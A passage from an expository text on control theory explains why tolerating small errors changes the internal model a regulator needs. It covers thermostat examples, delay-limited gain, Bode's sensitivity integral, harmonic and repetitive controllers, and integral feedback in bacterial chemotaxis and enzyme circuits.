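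Their controller places an internal model between the funnel controller and the plant. The funnel keeps a fixed minimum width, and the model generates the signal needed when the error is zero. They prove for a class of linear plants that the error stays inside the funnel, and that it tends to zero if one of the controller's gains is large enough. How large that gain must be depends on the plant, and they leave setting it automatically for future work.

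The internal model for the room's steady leak is a running total. Without it, the funnel thermostat with a bound of 0.1 degrees settled at an error of 0.097 degrees and a gain of 31. If a running total of the thermostat's own output is added to the control, the error tends to zero and the gain falls back to 1. The running total supplies the steady 1,500 watts, so the gain has to be high only when something pushes the room's temperature towards the edge of the funnel.

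Berger and colleagues tested the combination in a simulation of an unstable plant that had to follow a constant plus a sinusoid of five cycles per second. The funnel narrowed to 0.2 on either side of the target. Without the model, the error kept oscillating inside the funnel, and the gain oscillated too. With a model that could generate both the constant and the sinusoid, the error tended to zero and the gain oscillated less.

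The funnel also protects against mistakes in the model. Funnel control can handle the plant and the model together whichever signals the model generates, so if the designer got the frequency wrong, the error would no longer tend to zero but would stay within the funnel. Berger and colleagues also expect the combined controller to be less sensitive to measurement noise, because the error stays further from the bound, but they have not yet proved this.

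## Why an approximate model is needed when gain is limited

A thermostat without memory can meet any tolerance only if its designer can keep raising the gain. In a real room, something usually stops that. Suppose the sensor hangs far from the heater, and warm air takes six minutes to reach it. The thermostat then acts on an old error, and with a delay of τ = 0.1 hours the room obeys

dx/dt = −kx(t − τ) + d

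If the temperature settles, the error is still d/k. Whether it settles depends on the product kτ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) lists the cases for the equation du/dt = −u(t − τ), which is the room's equation with time measured in units of 1/k. Up to kτ = 1/e, about 0.37, the temperature approaches its final value without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2, it overshoots repeatedly, but the swings die out. At π/2 the swings can go on forever, and above π/2 they grow.

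At the limit, the swings repeat every four delays, or 24 minutes, so each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The heater runs hardest just as the room passes its target on the way up, which keeps the swing going.

The gain therefore has to stay below π/(2τ), which is 15.7 here, and the error stays above

2τd/π

This floor is about 0.064 degrees for a heat loss of 500 watts (d of size 1) and 0.19 degrees for 1,500 watts. To avoid overshoot as well, a designer has to keep the gain below 3.7, which leaves an error of at least 0.27 degrees at 500 watts.

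Making a thermostat respond to the error along a curve instead of a straight line does not lower the minimum achievable error. To keep the error within ε for every disturbance between −d and d, the control has to change by 2d while the error changes by at most 2ε. The curve's slope must therefore be at least d/ε somewhere, and an equilibrium at that point is unstable if τd/ε exceeds π/2.

Delay also makes sliding mode control inexact. Suppose the unit that always heats or cools at 5 degrees an hour is in a room that loses 3 degrees an hour. With a six-minute delay, it keeps heating for six minutes after the room reaches its target and keeps cooling for six minutes after the room falls back below it. The temperature swings between 0.2 degrees above the target and 0.8 degrees below.

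Delays also limit the gain of living controllers. Bin and colleagues report that visual processing alone takes at least 100 milliseconds in humans and 20 milliseconds in dragonflies, which can catch prey within 150 milliseconds. In a loop like the room's, a delay of 100 milliseconds would limit the gain to 15.7 per second.

### Other limits on gain

Designers often leave fast effects out of the plant's equation, such as the time a radiator takes to warm up or a sensor takes to respond. One such lag makes the room swing at high gain but never makes it unstable. With two lags, T₁ and T₂, the loop is stable only for

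k < 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

If each lag is six minutes, the gain limit is 20, and a heat loss of 500 watts always leaves an error of more than 0.05 degrees. An engineer who worked from dx/dt = u + d would not predict this, because in that equation every positive gain keeps the system stable.

Sensor noise sets a softer limit. Chen, in *Principles of Feedback Design*, a set of lecture notes, describes it with two ratios that depend on the loop gain L:

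S = 1/(1 + L),  T = L/(1 + L)

The sensitivity S is the size of the control error with feedback divided by its size without. The complementary sensitivity T measures how closely the plant follows both its reference signal and the sensor's measurement errors. S and T always add up to 1, so at any frequency where feedback nearly removes the control error, the plant follows the measurement errors almost fully. If a thermostat's sensor reads 0.1 degrees too high all day, the thermostat holds the room 0.1 degrees too cold, even with an internal model.

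Fast noise mostly affects the heater. If the reading jitters by 0.01 degrees every few seconds, a thermostat with k = 100 makes the heating jitter by 500 watts, while one with k = 5 makes it jitter by 25 watts.

Heaters also have a maximum power. With k = 100, a 3,000-watt heater goes from off to full power within 0.06 degrees. Raising the gain further makes the heater behave more like a switch.

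### A memory that slowly forgets

A tolerance allows the running total of integral control to be less than perfect. Suppose it slowly forgets past errors, at a leak rate a:

dz/dt = mx − az,  u = −kx − z

Engineers call this memory a leaky integrator. When the room comes to rest, z = (m/a)x, and the error is

x = d / (k + m/a)

With k = 5 and m = 10, the loop stays stable even with the six-minute delay. With k = 5 alone, a heat loss of 500 watts leaves an error of 0.2 degrees. A tolerance of 0.01 degrees requires k + m/a to be at least 100, so the leak rate a can be at most about 0.105 per hour. For a tolerance of 0.001 degrees, a can be at most about 0.010 per hour. Both tolerances are well below the floor of 0.064 degrees.

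The total stored in memory now supplies most of the heating, 95 per cent at a leak rate of 0.105 and 99.5 per cent at 0.010. The present error supplies the rest.

When the measured error stays at zero, a plain thermostat stops heating at once. With a leaky integrator at a leak rate of 0.105, the heating drops by 5 per cent and then fades, halving about every seven hours. At a leak rate of 0.010, it takes nearly three days to halve. A controller that kept an exact running total would continue heating at the same power indefinitely.

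In terms of transfer functions, the controller is k + m/(s + a), with a pole at −a, while the exact model has its pole at 0. If the designer can't raise k above some limit K or m above some limit M, a tolerance ε requires

a ≤ M / (d/ε − K)

For small ε this is close to Mε/d, so the controller's pole has to approach the exact model's pole in proportion to the tolerance.

The same happens with the daily swing. The oscillator mistakenly set to 23 hours left a temperature swing of 0.012 degrees, and one set to 23.5 hours would leave 0.006. To keep the swing within 0.001 degrees with the same k = 3 and m = 2, the period must be accurate to within about five and a half minutes.

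The relation between leak rate and tolerance depends on the controller's form. Suppose the thermostat has a second leaky total that adds up the first, with the control C(s) = 5 + 10/(s + a) + 10/(s + a)². The leak rate a can then be 0.38 for a tolerance of 0.01 degrees and 0.105 for 0.001 degrees. It falls roughly with the square root of the tolerance, but it still has to go to zero as the tolerance does.

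A designer may build such a memory without thinking of it as a model. Suppose an engineer wants a gain of 100 against steady errors, but only 5 against fast changes, so that the delay does no harm. A simple way to do this is to add a slow filter to the plain thermostat:

C(s) = 5 + 95a/(s + a)

This is the leaky integrator again, with m = 95a. Slowing down part of a high-gain controller gives the controller a memory that holds an approximate copy of the heat loss.

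### Gain in a narrow band

For other disturbances, the required gain follows from the formula for S. To reduce the error at frequency ω to ε times what it would be without feedback, the loop gain at ω must be at least 1/ε − 1, or about 1/ε when ε is small. Without feedback, the daily 500-watt swing would move the room's temperature by 3.8 degrees either way, so reducing this to 0.01 degrees requires a loop gain of about 380 at that frequency. The plant contributes a factor of 3.8, so the controller must contribute about 100.

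The designer can raise the gain at all frequencies or only near ω. Which of these is possible depends on a result of the engineer Hendrik Bode about the logarithm of S, which is negative where feedback reduces the error and positive where feedback enlarges it. Chen gives the result in several versions. They depend on the relative degree of the loop, which is how many more poles than zeros L has. For a stable L of relative degree two or more,

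∫ ln |S(iω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. Any reduction of the error at some frequencies therefore enlarges it at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

For relative degree one, the right-hand side is negative instead of zero. The room without delay has L = k/s and

∫ ln |S(iω)| dω = −πk/2

Here feedback reduces the error at every frequency, and more gain reduces it further. For loops described by ordinary differential equations, the trade-off applies only if the relative degree is at least two, which is why the plain thermostat could keep the error small with high gain alone in the idealized room.

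Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, explains the difference geometrically. The sensitivity exceeds 1 wherever L lies inside the circle of radius 1 centred at −1 in the complex plane. A loop of relative degree two enters this circle at high frequencies, where L is close to a small negative number, while the loop k/s always stays outside it.

Few real control loops avoid this trade-off. Chen points out that the response of mechanical systems usually falls off faster than 1/s. In digital control, the trade-off applies even at relative degree one, because the controller holds each output constant until its next sample. A delay also removes the favourable term −πk/2, so the integral is zero for the room with the six-minute delay.

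The table compares five controllers for that room. The last column gives the factor by which feedback enlarges the worst-affected swing. For each controller, that swing has a period between 24 and 45 minutes.

| Controller | Steady error at 500 watts (degrees) | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| k = 10 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| k = 15 | 0.067 | 26 |
| k = 5, m = 10, a = 0.105 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
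| k = 5, m = 10, a = 0.010 | 0.001 | 1.8 |

Tripling the gain reduces the steady error to a third but makes the room's control loop almost unstable. Adding the leaky integrator reduces the error by a factor of 20 or 200 and hardly affects stability, because it raises the gain only for slow changes.

Almost all the amplification has to fit within what Stein (2003) calls the available bandwidth, the limit up to which real hardware follows its design. Beyond that limit, unmodelled dynamics, digital implementation, power limits and nonlinearities make the hardware depart from its design, and the most an engineer can guarantee is that the loop gain falls off quickly. In theory, a designer could spread the amplification over high frequencies until it was too thin to notice, but the loop would then have to follow a precisely designed response over an enormous range of frequencies, most of it beyond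 the available bandwidth.

Together with Bode's integral, this gives a price for small errors. Suppose a stable loop has available bandwidth Ω and has to keep |S| at or below ε over a band of width W. The largest amplification M then satisfies, roughly,

M ≥ (1/ε)^(W/(Ω − W))

For ε = 0.01, a band that takes up half the available bandwidth requires a hundredfold amplification elsewhere. A band of one tenth requires amplification by a factor of only 1.7, and a band of one hundredth by a factor of 1.05. A high loop gain is therefore practical only in a narrow band, and the designer has to know where to place that band. The disturbance must also be concentrated there, as a steady heat loss or a daily swing is. If the disturbance is spread over most of the available bandwidth, an internal model in the feedback loop cannot overcome this limit.

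Reducing the error to exactly zero at a single frequency costs surprisingly little. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, works through Stein's example, in which |S| rises in a straight line from zero at zero frequency to its peak at a frequency Ω₁ and stays there up to Ω. The peak is

M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ω]

where p is the rate at which the uncontrolled plant diverges, or zero if the plant is stable. The error vanishes at zero frequency, as it does with an exact running total, yet M is finite.

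The example comes from the X-29, an experimental aircraft that was unstable without its control system. With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ω = 40, all per second, the formula gives M = 1.7. For a stable aircraft with the same Ω₁ and Ω, M would be 1.08, so the instability accounts for most of the amount by which M exceeds 1. Stein attributed the limit of 40 mainly to structural vibrations. Grauer disputes this because on the X-29 these vibrations began at about 70 per second.

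### The approximate internal model theorem

These calculations concern linear loops and particular controllers. In *An approximate internal model principle*, Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias (2008) prove a more general result for nonlinear systems, extending Sontag's theorem on signal detection from exact to approximate regulation. They covered the linear case in a 2006 conference paper, *Signal detection and approximate adaptation implies an approximate internal model*. They were interested in living cells, which may adapt only partially.

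The theorem is about a family of systems, one for each small value of a parameter ε:

dx/dt = f(x, ε) + d·g(x, ε),  y = h(x, ε)

The state x now covers plant and controller together, d is the disturbance, and y is the error. The parameter could be any imperfection in the system, such as the leak rate of a memory. A quantity is "of order ε" if it is at most some constant times ε when ε is small. Andrews and colleagues make three main assumptions:

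- The functions f, g and h depend smoothly on x and ε, including at ε = 0.
- The error and its first r derivatives eventually stay within a bound of order ε, for every disturbance the exosystem can generate.
- The system detects signals in the same way for every ε. That is, the disturbance directly affects the r-th derivative of y and no earlier one, and r does not depend on ε.

They also carry over Sontag's other conditions on the exosystem and on f and g.

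Under these assumptions, the system contains an approximate internal model. One part of the system, with state z, takes only y as input. For every disturbance d in the family, this part has a motion along which y is of order ε and some function φ(z) stays within order ε of d.

The proof follows Sontag's, with small quantities where his has zeros:

1. For each disturbance, Andrews and colleagues find a limiting motion along which y and its first r derivatives are of order ε at all times, not just eventually.
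2. They add ε to the state as a variable that never changes. The coordinate change then separates y and its first r − 1 derivatives from z, and it also depends smoothly on ε.
3. In the new coordinates, the r-th derivative of y equals b + ad, where a is never zero. This gives d = (y^(r) − b)/a.
4. They define φ(z) as −b/a, with a and b evaluated at zero error and ε = 0. Along the limiting motion, y^(r) is of order ε. Because a and b are smooth, their actual values differ from the ones in φ by order ε. So φ(z) differs from d by order ε as well.

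The thermostat with the leaky integrator is a simple case, with equations dx/dt = −kx − z + d and dz/dt = mx − εz, where ε is the leak rate. The equations are smooth in ε, and d affects the first derivative of the error for every ε, so r = 1. Here φ(z) = z. Once the room has settled, z differs from d by kx, which is close to (k/m)εd. With k = 5 and m = 10, the difference is about 5 per cent at a leak rate of 0.105, which matches the split between the proportional term and the integrator found earlier.

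The assumption about derivatives is necessary because an error can be small and still change fast. A unit that switches between heating and cooling every few seconds keeps the room close to its target, but the temperature is always either rising at 2 degrees an hour or falling at 8. Step 4 fails for this unit because y^(r) is not small.

In effect, the result shows only that systems close to an exact regulator contain something close to an exact model. It describes what happens as ε goes to zero, and the constants behind "order ε" may be large, so it does not specify how accurate the model must be in a single system with an error of 0.1 degrees. It also requires a smooth path from the imperfect system to a limiting system with no error at ε = 0.

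### Why high gain falls outside the theorem

The plain thermostat in the room without delay seems to contradict the theorem. Write its gain as 1/ε:

dx/dt = −x/ε + d

A steady heat loss leaves an error of εd, which is of order ε, and the error's derivative tends to zero. The disturbance affects dx/dt directly, whatever the value of ε. But the error x is the system's only state, so no other state can serve as z.

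The smoothness assumption fails because −x/ε is not defined at ε = 0. This matters at step 4 of the proof, where the term b is −x/ε. At the error x = εd, b equals −d however small ε is, but at zero error it equals 0. Replacing the first value with the second, which was harmless in the smooth case, discards the entire disturbance.

A change of units doesn't rescue the argument. If time is measured in units of ε, so that s = t/ε, the equation becomes

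dx/ds = −x + εd

This is smooth in ε, but the disturbance is now multiplied by ε, so it disappears at ε = 0. The system no longer detects signals in the same way for every ε, so another assumption fails. The theorem also doesn't apply to funnel controllers when the designer makes the funnel ever narrower, because the gain then has to grow without limit.

The two results are therefore compatible. If the system's equations stay smooth as the error shrinks to zero, the controller must contain an approximate model. High gain avoids this requirement by making terms in the equations grow without bound.

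The theorem covers ordinary differential equations, so it does not apply to the room with a delay, but it does apply to the room with a slow radiator and a slow sensor. In that second room, the loop is unstable for k above 20, so a designer cannot let k grow like 1/ε. To keep reducing the error, the controller needs a memory to supply the extra gain against steady heat losses. One example is the leaky integrator, whose equations remain smooth as its leak rate goes to zero.

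## How the required model grows as the tolerance shrinks

In the linear loops so far, a smaller tolerance required a more accurate model but not a larger one. The leaky integrator stores a single number at every leak rate, and one oscillator is enough for a daily swing however small the error has to be. But in a nonlinear plant, the signal that cancels a disturbance may contain infinitely many frequencies even when the disturbance has only one.

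### One frequency becomes many

Suppose the thermostat sets the voltage across an electric heater instead of its power. The power is proportional to the square of the voltage. To cancel a heat loss of 1,500 watts that rises and falls by 500 watts over the day, the voltage must be proportional to

√(3 + sin ωt)

This signal repeats every day and is the sum of a constant and sinusoids, called harmonics, at frequencies ω, 2ω, 3ω and so on. The second harmonic is about 4 per cent as large as the first, and the third about 0.4 per cent. A thermostat with a running total and a daily oscillator can supply only the constant and the first harmonic, so the room temperature still swings slightly with a period of 12 hours, and even less at shorter periods.

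An engineer who knows the square law can avoid this. The running total and the oscillator generate 3 + sin ωt, and the controller takes the square root. Three stored numbers then produce infinitely many harmonics in exactly the right proportions. But if the heater's resistance rises as it warms up, the required proportions change and the square root no longer gives them. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi, in *Harmonic Internal Models for Structurally Robust Periodic Output Regulation*, call such designs fragile. A small change in the plant can take the cancelling signal out of the class the designer assumed.

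Constant disturbances do not cause this problem, because any function of a constant is also constant. Bin and colleagues note that integral control stays exact under small nonlinear changes in the plant if the disturbance is small and constant and the undisturbed loop is stable.

### Why no finite memory is enough

For disturbances that oscillate, Bin and colleagues proved that no finite memory can cope with every small change in the plant. Their counterexample is the heated room again, with a disturbance sin t. A single oscillator cancels it exactly. They then let the plant change to

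dx/dt = u + w₁ + q(w₁, w₂),  w₁ = sin t,  w₂ = cos t

where q is any continuous function whose values stay below some small limit. The exosystem does not change, and the designer knows its frequency. If q had to be linear, the oscillator would still be enough. Their Theorem 5 covers arbitrary q: however small the limit, no controller with smooth equations and a finite number of state variables drives the error to zero for every q below it. The proof is a counting argument:

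1. At zero error, the controller has to generate −sin t − q by itself, for each possible q.
2. A small q can add any harmonic. Since sin 2t = 2 sin t cos t, for example, q = 0.002w₁w₂ adds a second harmonic of amplitude 0.001. Every sin nt and cos nt is likewise a polynomial in sin t and cos t. So for any N, some allowed q produces each sufficiently small combination of a constant and the first N harmonics. It takes 2N + 1 numbers to specify such a combination: one for the constant and two for each harmonic.
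3. The starting state determines which signal the controller generates. If the exosystem and controller together have m state variables, there is a smooth map from an m-dimensional space of starting states to those 2N + 1 numbers. Such a map cannot fill a region with more than m dimensions, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square. Therefore m must be at least 2N + 1.
4. The designer fixes m by building the controller, but N can be any whole number. Once 2N + 1 exceeds m, there is some q that the controller cannot cancel.

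A controller with 1,000 state variables, for example, brings m to 1,002, so some arbitrarily small combination of a constant and the first 501 harmonics defeats it. (The paper states the requirement as more than 2N + 1, but its proof gives at least 2N + 1. A running total with N oscillators has exactly that many state variables and generates all the signals in question.)

The argument allows for nonlinear models like the square root above. Such a model can generate infinitely many harmonics, but it cannot adjust them all independently. The argument also works with smooth changes in the plant. The functions q in the proof are polynomials, so when they are small enough their slopes are small too.

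This is why Bin and colleagues recommend approximate regulation for uncertain nonlinear plants. How far the recommendation applies depends on which changes the designer must allow for. They list earlier results in which a finite linear model is exact because the plant's equations are polynomials of a fixed degree and only the coefficients vary.

They do not rule out exact regulation by controllers that switch or controllers with infinitely many state variables. In the counterexample, an idealized switching unit that always heats or cools at 2 degrees an hour cancels sin t + q for every small q, whatever harmonics q contains. When they wrote, it was not known whether switching could restore exactness for nonlinear plants in general. They add that building either kind of controller may require approximations that spoil the exactness.

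### What a finite model still removes

A controller with finite memory can use a running total and N oscillators, at frequencies ω, 2ω, …, Nω, all driven by the error. As in the linear room, each oscillator removes its own frequency from the settled error, and the running total removes the average.

This requires the loop to stay bounded and to settle into a motion with the same period as the disturbance. A nonlinear loop may not do this, and can instead respond to a daily disturbance with a pattern that repeats every two days, or never. Bin and colleagues give two conditions that each guarantee the right period. The first is that the disturbance is small and the undisturbed loop returns to rest exponentially fast. The second, which also covers large disturbances, is that any two motions of the loop under the same disturbance converge to each other.

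When the loop does settle in this way, a small change in the plant alters the shape of the remaining error, but the error's average and first N harmonics remain exactly zero. Bin and colleagues extend this result to any finite list of frequencies, which don't have to be multiples of one another, provided that the long-run averages that define each component exist.

### From harmonics to a tolerance

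Removing some harmonics does not guarantee that the error is small, because the others may be large. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi, in *Approximate Regulation for Nonlinear Systems in Presence of Periodic Disturbances*, close this gap with a limit on how fast the error can change. A sinusoid of a given size changes faster at a higher frequency, so if the error never changes faster than V, its high harmonics have to be small. When the first N harmonics and the average are missing, the error satisfies

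root-mean-square error ≤ V / ((N + 1)ω)

The root-mean-square (r.m.s.) error is the square root of the average squared error over one period. Keeping it within a tolerance ε takes at most about V/(ωε) harmonics, where V limits how fast the error can change and ω is the angular frequency of the cycle. If a room's temperature error never changes faster than 1 degree an hour, 39 harmonics guarantee an r.m.s. error within 0.1 degrees over a daily cycle, and 382 guarantee 0.01 degrees. A model with N harmonics has 2N + 1 state variables, so the size that guarantees a given tolerance grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

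This is a worst case. Far fewer harmonics are enough if their amplitudes are known to fall off quickly. Take a daily disturbance whose nth harmonic has amplitude 1/n² degrees an hour, so that the first harmonic is the familiar 500-watt swing. A sinusoid of amplitude A has an r.m.s. value of A/√2, so a model of the first N harmonics leaves an unmodelled part with an r.m.s. value of

√(½ × (1/(N+1)⁴ + 1/(N+2)⁴ + …))

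The unmodelled part of the disturbance is 0.203 degrees an hour for N = 1 and 0.031 for N = 5, or about 28 and 4 per cent of the whole. In the linear room without delay, the loop is stable with any number of oscillators, and the r.m.s. error is at most the unmodelled part divided by the gain k. The last column of the table gives a gain large enough to keep this error within 0.01 degrees.

| Harmonics in the model | Unmodelled part (watts, r.m.s.) | Sufficient gain k |
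|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 74 |
| 1 | 101 | 20 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.2 |

A designer can thus replace gain with a larger model, which matters when delay or noise limits the gain.

For this disturbance, reducing the unmodelled part to a tenth takes about 4.6 times as many harmonics. For the heater voltage √(3 + sin ωt), the same reduction takes at most two more harmonics, because each harmonic is less than a fifth as large as the one before. The size of the model therefore depends on both the tolerance and how smooth the cancelling signal is.

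In their paper on harmonic models, Astolfi and colleagues simulated a plant in which the control multiplies the state, with a disturbance made up of a constant and one sinusoid. The settled error was 0.01 with one oscillator, 0.00099 with two, 0.00012 with three, 0.000022 with four and 0.000013 with five. Except for the last step, the error fell much faster than the worst-case bound.

### Adding oscillators without losing stability

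In the 2015 version of this result, the largest disturbance allowed may depend on the number of oscillators. If a designer adds oscillators to reduce the error, the guarantee might no longer cover the actual disturbance.

Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2021), in *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems*, remove this weakness for plants in which the control acts directly on the error's rate of change and the rest of the plant settles by itself when the error is zero. They give each higher oscillator less influence on the control, for example by weighting the nth in proportion to 1/n^1.5, so that the weights have a finite sum. They prove that one gain then works for any number of oscillators N, from the same set of starting states. The r.m.s. error is at most a constant divided by N + 1, and the largest error is at most another constant divided by the gain.

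However, some of the loop's motions die out more and more slowly as the number of oscillators N grows, and with infinitely many oscillators, exponential convergence is no longer guaranteed.

Astolfi and colleagues tested the design on a nonlinear plant with a disturbance of period 1 and compared it with plain high gain. The table shows the largest settled error with and without measurement noise.

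| Controller | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 2 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Gain 20 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Gain 40 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Gain 2, running total | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| The same, 1 oscillator | 0.092 | 0.25 |
| The same, 2 oscillators | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| The same, 3 oscillators | 0.0049 | 0.17 |
| The same, 4 oscillators | 0.00000003 | 0.17 |
| 3 oscillators, frequencies 1% too low | 0.084 | 0.23 |
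| 3 oscillators, frequencies 5% too low | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Without noise, one oscillator at gain 2 does better than a gain of 40 alone. With noise, the third and fourth oscillators hardly help, because noise causes most of the error. The noisy comparison may slightly favour the internal-model controller, because the printed equations leave the noise out of its plain gain term.

The last two rows show that a larger model helps only if it is accurate. With frequencies 5 per cent too low, the second and third oscillators made almost no difference to the error. The loop still settled, and its error was much smaller than with a gain of 2 alone.

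### A memory that holds a whole day

A controller can model all the harmonics at once by replaying the past. In repetitive control, which engineers introduced in the 1980s, the memory is a delay of exactly one period T. For the room, it could be

z(t) = z(t − T) + mx(t),  u = −kx − z

At zero error, z repeats its values from the previous day, so it can generate any daily pattern. The delay is equivalent to an infinite set of oscillators, one for each multiple of ω. The memory's state is a whole day's heating pattern, which takes infinitely many numbers to specify.

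For the same class of plants, Astolfi and colleagues proved that infinitely many oscillators drive the error to zero, even when the plant changes. This settles one of the two open possibilities for these plants, which include the room in the counterexample if q is smooth enough. The infinite controller requires the exact period, and they describe it as impossible to implement. A digital thermostat that stored its output every ten minutes would keep 144 numbers a day, enough for a constant and 71 harmonics by the 2N + 1 count.

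### Errors spread over space

A controller can need infinitely many state variables even when the plant is linear and the exosystem has only a few frequencies. A linear controller needs one copy of the exosystem for each regulated output, which is why two rooms needed two running totals. If the temperature has to be right at every point along a wall, there are infinitely many outputs, so the controller needs infinitely many copies.

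The main example in *Approximate Robust Output Regulation of Boundary Control Systems* (Humaloja, Kurula and Paunonen, 2017) is a wave equation, of the kind that describes a vibrating membrane, with forces acting along part of the edge. The controller has to make the velocity at every point of that part follow a reference signal. The paper proves that a controller can do this exactly and robustly only if every pattern of error along that part of the edge affects the controller's memory. If some pattern had no effect, the controller could not correct an error of that shape, and some reference signal would produce one. The memory therefore needs at least one dimension for each independent pattern, and in this example there are infinitely many.

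For approximate regulation, the designer can choose a finite set of patterns and give the controller one copy of the exosystem for each. The controller then tracks the part of the reference signal that those patterns can represent. Humaloja and colleagues define the tolerance δ as a bound on the squared error over each unit of time, relative to the squared size of the exosystem's initial state. For any positive δ, some finite controller meets the tolerance on the plant it was designed for. If the plant changes slightly and the loop stays stable, the error stays bounded, but the bound may exceed δ.

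Humaloja and colleagues also construct a finite controller that regulates the original plant exactly, with only one state variable for each exosystem frequency. This controller is not guaranteed to be robust. For these plants, a controller needs infinite memory only if it must be both exact and robust.

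## Adaptation in living cells: evidence from approximate regulators

Living cells can help test what approximate regulation requires, because evolution selected their circuits only for working well enough and no designer put a model into them. Biologists can also inspect the circuits, change the amounts of individual proteins and build new circuits from the same parts.

Most of the evidence concerns adaptation, in which a cell responds to a sudden change in its surroundings and then returns to its earlier level of activity, even though the change persists. In control theory terms, the change is the disturbance, and the error is the difference between the cell's activity and that earlier level. Adaptation requires an initial response as well as a small final error.

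### Bacterial chemotaxis

The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Attractant molecules bind to receptors on its surface and lower the activity of an enzyme attached to them, which controls the motors that drive the bacterium. After a sudden rise in attractant, the enzyme's activity drops and then returns almost exactly to its earlier level.

The standard explanation is a model by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler. One enzyme, CheR, attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active. It works at full capacity, so its rate r is constant. Another enzyme, CheB, removes methyl groups, but only from active receptors. If M is the methylation level and A the activity, then

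dM/dt = r − bA = −b(A − A*),  A* = r/b

The methylation level M stops changing only when the activity is A*, which does not depend on the amount of attractant. M is therefore a running total of past errors, like the thermostat's z. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that integral control is inherent in the model, and argued that some form of it is necessary for perfect adaptation that survives changes in the cell's proteins. Earlier experiments had found that adaptation stays precise even when the amounts of these proteins change greatly. This is consistent with the equation, in which extra CheR raises A* but the activity still returns to the new A* after every step in attractant.

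### Two rates that must match

The model is exact only if CheB works equally fast on active receptors with and without attractant. Andrews and colleagues let the two rates differ by ε, as an example of their approximate internal model theorem. Let R₀ and R₁ be the amounts of receptor, without and with attractant, that are able to be active, and let α₀ and α₁ be the fractions of them that are active. The activity is A = α₀R₀ + α₁R₁. If CheB's rates are k and k + ε, the total P = R₀ + R₁ obeys

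dP/dt = r − kA − εα₁R₁

When ε is zero, P is an exact integrator. Otherwise, the activity comes to rest at

A = A* / (1 + sε/k),  A* = r/k

where s is the share of the activity that comes from receptors with attractant. Since s lies between 0 and 1, a mismatch of 1 per cent between the rates makes the resting activity vary with attractant by at most about 1 per cent.

The integrator becomes approximate too. While the activity is exactly A*, R₁ equals (α₀P − A*)/(α₀ − α₁), so P changes at a rate proportional to ε instead of standing still. Attractant makes receptors less active, so α₀ is larger than α₁. A positive ε therefore gives a leaky integrator with leak rate

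a = εα₀α₁ / (α₀ − α₁)

When ε is negative, the stored total drifts away from its resting value, but the whole system remains stable if ε is small.

Because this example starts from an exact regulator and makes it slightly worse, it does not show that selection for approximate adaptation would produce such a circuit.

### A search through small enzyme circuits

Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, came closer to testing this by searching every wiring of three enzymes. Enzyme A receives the input, C provides the output, and B can play any role. Each of the nine possible links, including those from an enzyme to itself, can be activating, inhibiting or absent. This gives 3⁹ = 19,683 wirings, of which 16,038 connect the input to the output.

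For each wiring, they simulated 10,000 sets of randomly sampled reaction constants, about 160 million circuits in all. They raised the input by 20 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.6. A circuit passed if its output first changed by more than 20 per cent and then settled within 2 per cent of its original level.

About 0.01 per cent of the circuits passed. Ma and colleagues counted a wiring as robust if more than 10 of its 10,000 versions passed, and 395 wirings did. All of them contained at least one of two designs:

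- A negative feedback loop with a buffer. The output changes B, and B acts back on the output, directly or through A. B integrates the error.
- An incoherent feedforward loop with a proportioner. The input raises the output by one path and lowers it by another, through B. The level of B is proportional to that of A, so the two effects cancel once B has caught up.

Ma and colleagues assigned 166 of the wirings to the feedback class and 229 to the feedforward class. One of the simplest feedback circuits has the same structure as the Barkai–Leibler model of chemotaxis. *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* presents a newer search method that favours simple networks. It recovered 31 of the 395 wirings, with examples from both classes. Ma and colleagues also point to simulated evolution by Paul François and Eric Siggia, which rewarded circuits for both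 response and precision. The evolved circuits seem to belong to the same two classes.

This is good evidence that an approximate criterion can select for designs capable of exact adaptation, because the search required only 2 per cent accuracy and did not specifically reward integrators.

However, the criterion also rules out circuits that rely on high gain alone. In the idealized room, the thermostat without memory lets the temperature move steadily to its new value, so its largest error is its final error. A circuit that behaves this way fails the test however small its error, because the initial response must be more than ten times the final error. The search therefore shows what small enzyme circuits need for precise adaptation, but not what they need just to keep the error small.

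Its results also come from three-enzyme networks and depend on the ranges of constants sampled. *Local imperfect feedback control in non-equilibrium biophysical systems enabled by thermodynamic constraints* (Floyd, Dinner and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) studies larger networks in which molecules switch between states one at a time, with simple feedback that amounts to integral control. It finds that the wiring around an integrator need not be special. If a single quantity regulates one of these networks and the loop is stable near its resting point, the loop is stable from every starting point, whatever the wiring.

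### Steep responses as high gain

The buffer in Ma and colleagues' feedback design is an exact integrator only if the enzymes that act on it are fully saturated, which means that adding more of the molecules they act on does not speed them up. In the circuit they analyse in detail, the active fraction B of the buffer enzyme obeys

dB/dt = kC(1 − B)/(1 − B + K) − gB/(B + K)

Here C is the output, and K, which can differ between the two terms, measures how far the enzymes are from saturation. If K is very small, the equation is close to dB/dt = k(C − C*), with C* = g/k. If B has to move from 0.4 to 0.6 to compensate for a change in the input, the resting output changes by 15 per cent when K = 0.1, but by only 1.6 per cent when K = 0.01, which is within the search's tolerance.

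Biochemists use the term zero-order ultrasensitivity for this steep response, in which a tiny change in C produces a large change in the resting value of B. It is the cell's version of high gain, but it also gives the buffer a longer memory. Near B = 0.5, the effect of past errors fades about seven times more slowly with K = 0.01 than with K = 0.1. In the notation of the leaky integrator, the gain against steady errors is m/a, and saturation raises it mainly by lowering the leak rate a.

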